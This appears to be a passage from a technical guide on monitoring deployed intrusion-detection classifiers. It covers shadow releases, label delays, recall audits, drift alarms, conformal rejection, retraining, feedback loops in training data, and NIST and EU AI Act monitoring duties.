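The operator should set the limits before the release begins, because a bad week is easy to explain away afterwards. On the example network, with 10 million flows a day and a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent, a tenth of the machines should produce about 100 false alerts a day. If those alerts were independent, the count would exceed 130 on only one or two days in 1,000. In practice, a single backup can trigger dozens of false alerts at once, so the day-to-day variation during shadow deployment is a better guide for setting the limits than this calculation.

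Shadow deployment should last at least a month, to include events such as payroll runs. Even then, it doesn't fully reproduce live use. Attackers have no reason to change their methods, since the new detector blocks nothing. Analysts may examine a practice alert less carefully than a real one, and the old defences keep stopping attacks that the new detector would face if it replaced them.

A limited release measures workload and false alerts well, but it doesn't measure detection of successful attacks well. The Illinois security team knew of 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022, so a one-month release on a tenth of its machines would probably include none.

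### Missing and late labels

Analysts check which alerts were correct, so they can measure precision. They cannot measure recall from alerts alone, because nobody examines the millions of flows that raised no alert. A detector that raises 500 correct alerts in a day may have caught 500 of 505 malicious flows or 500 of 1,000.

Late labels make even precision uncertain. Suppose a detector raised 1,000 alerts in March and that, by the end of April, analysts had confirmed 300, dismissed 500 and left 200 open. Precision is then between 30 and 50 percent. Leaving out the open alerts gives 37.5 percent, which is right only if they resemble the closed ones. They may not, because difficult alerts probably stay open longest. Grouping alerts by the date they were raised also helps, because otherwise a week spent clearing old alerts can look like a change in the detector.

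The obvious way to look for missed attacks is to examine a random sample of unflagged inputs. If *n* of them contain no attack, the 95 percent upper bound on the share of attacks, *p*, comes from

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

If an audit of 10,000 unflagged flows finds no attacks, the upper bound on the attack rate among unflagged flows is about 3 in 10,000. That is three times the base rate of 1 in 10,000, so the result does not rule out a detector that misses every attack. With such a detector, about 1 in 10,000 unflagged flows would be malicious, and a sample of this size would contain none 37 percent of the time. At five minutes per flow, the audit would take one analyst 104 working days. To show that the detector misses at most a tenth of the malicious flows, the team would have to examine 300,000 unflagged flows and find no attacks.

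The calculation also assumes that analysts recognise every attack they examine and that the flows are independent. But attacks come in clusters, so examining a random sample of machines, each for a whole day, may be a better use of the analysts' time.

**Sampling by score** concentrates the work on inputs that the detector nearly flagged. Suppose the team takes 1,000 of the 10,000 flows that scored just below the threshold, and another 1,000 from the remaining 10 million or so. It finds 20 malicious flows in the high-scoring sample and none in the other. To estimate the total, it has to weight each one by its chance of selection:

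estimated missed attacks = Σ 1/pᵢ, summed over the attacks found

Here pᵢ is the probability that flow *i* entered the sample. That probability was one in ten for the high-scoring flows, so the estimate is 200 missed flows. The sample of 2,000 contained 20 malicious flows, and an analyst who forgot the weights would conclude from this that the detector misses about 100,000 a day.

If the detector also raised 500 correct alerts, its recall is at most about 500/700, or 71 percent. It could be far lower, because as many as 30,000 attacks could have been missed among the low-scoring flows even though the sample of them contained none. Sampling near the threshold takes little effort and finds useful training examples, but an operator who audits only there will overestimate recall, because attacks that the detector confidently scored as harmless are never sampled.

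**Planted test attacks** have known labels, so testers can use them to measure recall directly. If the detector catches 95 of 100, recall on attacks of that kind is 95 percent, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 89 to 98 percent. The choice of attacks biases this estimate. Recall usually looks too high because testers and developers know the same public tools, but it can look too low if a tester picks only difficult techniques. Testers should vary the tools, machines and times, since repeated runs of one tool add little information. They should also hide the schedule from the analysts and remove the planted attacks from any training data.

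Incidents discovered by other means provide another check. In Illinois, the network alerts helped find at most seven of the 11 successful attacks, or 64 percent. The true share is probably lower, because the count excludes attacks that nobody noticed.

### Estimating performance without new labels

Operators usually have old labelled data and plenty of new unlabelled data. Under covariate shift, they can reweight the old examples to match the new inputs:

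R̂(f; Q) = (1/n) × Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ), where w(x) = Q(x)/P(x)

Nobody knows Q(x) and P(x) exactly, but a classifier trained to tell old inputs from new ones can estimate their ratio. If it trains on equal numbers of each and gives input *x* a probability c(x) of being new, the estimate is w(x) = c(x)/(1 − c(x)).

Suppose 900 of 1,000 old labelled flows are ordinary web traffic, on which the detector has an error rate of 1 percent. The other 100 use QUIC, where the error rate is 8 percent. The overall error rate is 1.7 percent. If QUIC now makes up half the traffic, each QUIC flow gets a weight of 5 and each of the others a weight of 0.56, which gives an estimated error rate of 4.5 percent. This estimate depends heavily on the 100 QUIC flows, so it is only about as precise as one from 360 unweighted flows, by the usual formula for effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw².

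This method fails if the correct labels for the same inputs have changed, or if the new traffic includes inputs that the old data lack.

Under label shift, the true-positive and false-positive rates stay the same, so the operator can work out the new base rate from the share of inputs that raise an alert, *q*:

π_new = (q − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Bayes' rule then gives the new precision. The operator can also correct each score, treated as a probability, by changing its odds:

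new odds = old odds × [π_new / (1 − π_new)] / [π_old / (1 − π_old)]

On a benchmark with seven benign flows per attack, a calibrated score of 0.70 means a 70 percent probability that the flow is malicious. Where one flow in 10,000 is malicious, the same score corresponds to a probability of about 0.16 percent.

When attacks are rare, a small change in the false-positive rate can cause a large error in the estimated base rate. On the example network, a detector with a true-positive rate of 99 percent and a false-positive rate of 0.01 percent has a precision of about 50 percent. If new software doubles the false-positive rate to 0.02 percent, precision falls to 33 percent. An operator who still assumes the old false-positive rate will attribute the extra alerts to attacks, calculate a base rate of 2 in 10,000 and conclude that precision has risen to 67 percent.

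Operators can also estimate the number of missed attacks by adding up the scores of all unflagged inputs, provided the scores are calibrated. But with 10 million unflagged flows, an average score that is too high by 0.0001 inflates the estimate by 1,000. Alalawi's tests showed that calibration can get much worse when new types of attack appear, which is when operators most need the estimate.

No method that uses only a classifier's inputs and scores can detect every drop in recall. If an intruder copies files in transfers that look exactly like the nightly backup, recall falls while the inputs and scores stay the same, so any estimate calculated from them stays the same too.

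### Alarms for drift in inputs and scores

A drift alarm warns the operator that new data differ from old data. The common version uses a two-sample test on the inputs:

1. Save a reference sample from a period when the detector worked well.
2. Each day, compare the distribution of each feature in the new data with the reference.
3. Raise an alarm if the difference exceeds a threshold.
4. Find out which feature changed, and whether the detector now makes more mistakes.

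The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses the largest gap between two cumulative distributions:

D = max |F_old(x) − F_new(x)|

where F(x) is the share of values at or below *x*. The population stability index (PSI), which is popular in industry, divides the values into bins and compares the old share pᵢ in each bin with the new share qᵢ:

PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ)

PSI is above zero even without drift, because small samples vary. With ten bins and a large reference sample, it averages about 9/*n* for a batch of *n* inputs. For a batch of 50, that is 0.18, close to the 0.2 threshold above which many teams raise an alarm.

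In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) measured how often several drift alarms went off when nothing had changed. The data were census records with 14 features, drawn at random on each of 30 simulated days. Adversarial validation, listed in the table, trains a classifier to tell old data from new. Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole records by their similarity.

| Days with a false alarm, out of 30 | Batch of 50 | 100 | 150 | 200 | 250 |
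|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Adversarial validation | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Kolmogorov–Smirnov | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| MMD | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

Singh then shifted the ages in the data. With the largest shift, 20 years, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test raised an alarm on up to 90 percent of the affected days and adversarial validation on up to 46 percent. MMD detected almost nothing, so its low number of false alarms is not a reason to prefer it.

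The PSI result is consistent with the arithmetic, but the Kolmogorov–Smirnov figures are suspiciously low. A single test run daily at the 5 percent level should raise about 1.5 false alarms in 30 days, and 14 independent tests should raise at least one on about 15 of those days. The usual remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. Singh says the correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results are identical with and without it. The study is good evidence against using PSI on small batches, but weak evidence about how often the other tests would raise false alarms.

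Large samples have the opposite problem. With 10 million flows in each period, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test at the 5 percent level detects a gap of about 0.0006, which ordinary changes between a Monday and a Tuesday would exceed. But a completely new attack that produced 1,000 flows a day would move the cumulative distribution by at most 0.0001. Harmless traffic would constantly set off the alarm, and the test could still miss every attack. Operators therefore do better to set the threshold from the differences between normal weeks, and to run separate tests on small groups of traffic, such as one server's connections.

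Monitoring the detector's scores avoids alarms about features that do not affect its decisions. The simplest way is to count alerts per day, which would quickly reveal the jump when the new backup software adds 5,000 false alerts. But a rise can come from more attacks or more false alerts, and a fall can come from fewer attacks or, as with the ageing Android classifiers, worse detection.

### Measured misses and false alarms

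*What Changed?* (2026) tested drift alarms on simulated data streams. In some streams, the rule that determined the correct label changed halfway through. In another, only the inputs changed, and in a control stream nothing did. D3, an alarm that uses only inputs, raised no false alarms but missed every change in the labelling rule.

Alarms that track the classifier's errors need labels, and they still did not solve the problem. When tuned to raise no false alarms on unchanging data, the ADWIN alarm missed 60 percent of the changes in one type of stream, and Page–Hinkley missed all of them. Two others raised false alarms at every setting tried. The alarms that could be tuned this way also reacted to the stream in which only the inputs had changed.

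The researchers count that last reaction as a mistake, because it implies a need to retrain when the labelling rule hasn't changed. An operator might disagree, since a classifier that makes more errors on unfamiliar inputs may well improve if it is trained on examples of them. The study's own method tracks changes in inputs and in labels separately. It made no mistakes in these tests, but the tests covered only a few artificial streams with ten runs each.

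*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) set alarm thresholds on shuffled data, a common way to imitate a period without drift. These thresholds gave false-alarm rates between 68 and 99 percent on two real streams in their original order. Shuffling removes the natural connection between neighbouring records, which makes normal variation look smaller than it is. Setting the thresholds on data in the original order removed the false alarms, but the alarms then missed almost all the errors that the researchers had added. Some of the "false" alarms were responses to real drift of a kind not being tested, but an operator would still have to decide what to do about them.

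*The Blind Spot Paradox* (2026) examined forests of decision trees that keep learning in service, updating after each labelled example and replacing trees that perform badly. Such a forest can adapt to a change before enough errors build up to set off the alarm, so the operator never learns that anything changed. Letting the alarm control when trees were replaced raised detection to only 49 percent in one setting, because small updates to the remaining trees accounted for 98.6 percent of the lost signal. A fixed forest avoided the problem but was up to about 24 percentage points less accurate after a complete change.

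Some operators may want only a quick recovery. Those who need a record of the change could run a fixed copy in shadow and track its errors while the adaptive version makes the decisions. This takes extra computing time and still requires labels to arrive promptly.

### Rejecting unfamiliar inputs

An operator can also let the classifier decline to decide. Transcend, a method for malware classifiers, does this with conformal prediction, a statistical technique that measures how well a new example fits earlier ones. *Transcending Transcend* (2020) put the method on a firmer theoretical footing and released an improved version, Transcendent. In simplified form, it works as follows:

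1. Choose a measure of how unusual a program is for its class, such as how close it lies to the classifier's decision boundary.
2. Calculate this measure for labelled calibration programs that the classifier did not train on.
3. When a new program arrives, let the classifier predict its class.
4. Calculate the share of calibration programs in that class that are at least as unusual. This share is the prediction's credibility.
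5. If the credibility is below a threshold for that class, reject the prediction and quarantine the program for an expert.

Suppose the classifier labels a program malicious, and 12 of 1,000 malicious calibration programs are at least as unusual as that program. The prediction's credibility is 1.2 percent, so a threshold of 5 percent would reject it. If nothing has changed, that threshold should reject about 5 percent of correctly classified programs. A rise in the rejection rate to 15 percent would be a warning of drift, and detecting it requires no labels.

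The method is far better suited to a company that receives a few hundred suspicious programs a day than to one that monitors network flows. Rejecting 5 percent of 10 million flows would give analysts 500,000 cases to review. Rejection also catches only inputs that look unusual, so an attack that closely imitates a backup would have high credibility as harmless traffic.

The Transcendent study tested its method on malware spanning five years, after removing sources of bias from the original evaluation. Any such test has to report the share of rejected inputs alongside the accuracy on the rest, because a classifier can score well by rejecting the difficult inputs. Kaya and colleagues found that, on users' computers, a modest gain in recall required rejecting two-thirds of the malware.

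### When to retrain

Monthly retraining recovered much of the lost accuracy in the Android studies, but nobody has established the best interval for intrusion detection. A sensible policy combines a fixed schedule with extra retraining when labelled samples or planted attacks show a clear loss. A drift alarm alone should start an investigation, since retraining is the wrong answer to several of its possible causes:

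| Cause | Typical evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Fault in data collection | One feature changes abruptly after a software update | Repair the fault and keep the affected data out of training |
| New harmless activity | The extra false alerts share one source | Add labelled examples, or an exception for that source |
| New base rate | Precision changes, but recall on planted attacks and the false-positive rate do not | Recalculate the scores and the threshold |
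| New or altered attacks | The detector misses planted attacks, or other tools find attacks it missed | Label examples and retrain |

A retrained detector should first pass two tests, one on labelled data newer than its training data and one on older attacks. The operator then has to choose its threshold again and repeat the release sequence, as with any new detector.

Shadow deployment is especially useful here because it allows a fair comparison even though nobody knows how many attacks there were. Suppose the old and new versions each flag 2,000 flows in a day, and both flag 1,800 of the same flows. Analysts need to examine only the 200 that the old version alone flagged and the 200 that the new version alone flagged. If 20 of the old version's 200 are malicious and 60 of the new version's 200 are, the new version caught 40 more malicious flows and raised 40 fewer false alerts.

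If the operator also labels the shared alerts, it can compare the two versions' recall. Suppose 900 of the 1,800 shared alerts are malicious. The new version then caught 960 malicious flows and the old one 920. Recall divides each count by the same total number of malicious flows, so the new version's recall is 960/920, or about 1.04, times the old one's. This comparison doesn't count attacks that both versions missed, so both could still have very low recall.

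### How a classifier's decisions distort its new data

A detector affects which inputs receive labels, and those labels train its successor. Suppose it catches 800 of 1,000 malicious flows and the operator treats every unflagged flow as harmless. The next version will train on 200 malicious flows labeled benign. If they all come from one technique, every recent example of that technique is mislabeled, and retraining makes the blind spot worse.

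Training only on reviewed alerts avoids those wrong labels, but then all the harmless examples will be ones that looked suspicious, so the detector may do badly on ordinary traffic.

Automatic blocking also distorts the data. A blocked program never runs, so the operator may not find out that it was harmless, in which case the false alarm stays in the training data labeled as an attack. Blocking also cuts attacks short, which leaves fewer examples of their later steps. Even human labels are not independent of the detector if analysts see its score before they decide.

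The best protection is a small random sample of both flagged and unflagged inputs that analysts label without seeing the score. The operator has to record each input's chance of selection, so that the weights used in the audit can also correct the training data. The system could send a random few borderline inputs to an analyst instead of blocking them. Doing this with inputs that are almost certainly malicious would be reckless, so the data will always contain less information about those.

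### What NIST and the EU AI Act ask for

The US standards agency NIST has so far described the problem without setting requirements. Its March 2026 report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on three workshops and 87 papers and divides monitoring into six categories: functionality, operations, human factors, security, compliance and large-scale impacts. Workshop participants complained of a lack of trusted standards, and some did not know what to measure or what to do after finding an anomaly. The report mainly concerns generative AI, but Rao and colleagues consider its concepts relevant to other machine learning. They count a system as deployed once it is at least partly in operation, which would include a limited release.

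The EU's AI Act imposes monitoring duties only for systems it classifies as high-risk. Article 72, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires providers to have a monitoring plan and to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's lifetime. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires organisations that use such a system to monitor its operation and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If they have reason to think it presents a risk, they must suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

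In July 2026, the European Union postponed its main rules for high-risk AI, including Article 26. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products covered by certain EU safety laws, such as toys. According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*, the Commission no longer has to issue a binding template for monitoring plans, but must publish guidance with a template by 2 September 2027.

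The starting date of Article 72 is less clear because the article is outside the postponed part of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* treats it as having applied to some AI in regulated products since 2 August 2026. But the rules that define those systems as high-risk, and the requirements that monitoring is supposed to check, do not apply until 2028.

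Most intrusion detectors probably fall outside these duties. The European Commission's examples of out-of-scope systems include one that monitors an energy grid's network traffic solely for cybersecurity. Operators who are covered should treat the six months as a minimum, since antivirus verdicts on new malware can take about a year to settle. An operator who has deleted the logs by then can't check which of the detector's decisions were right.
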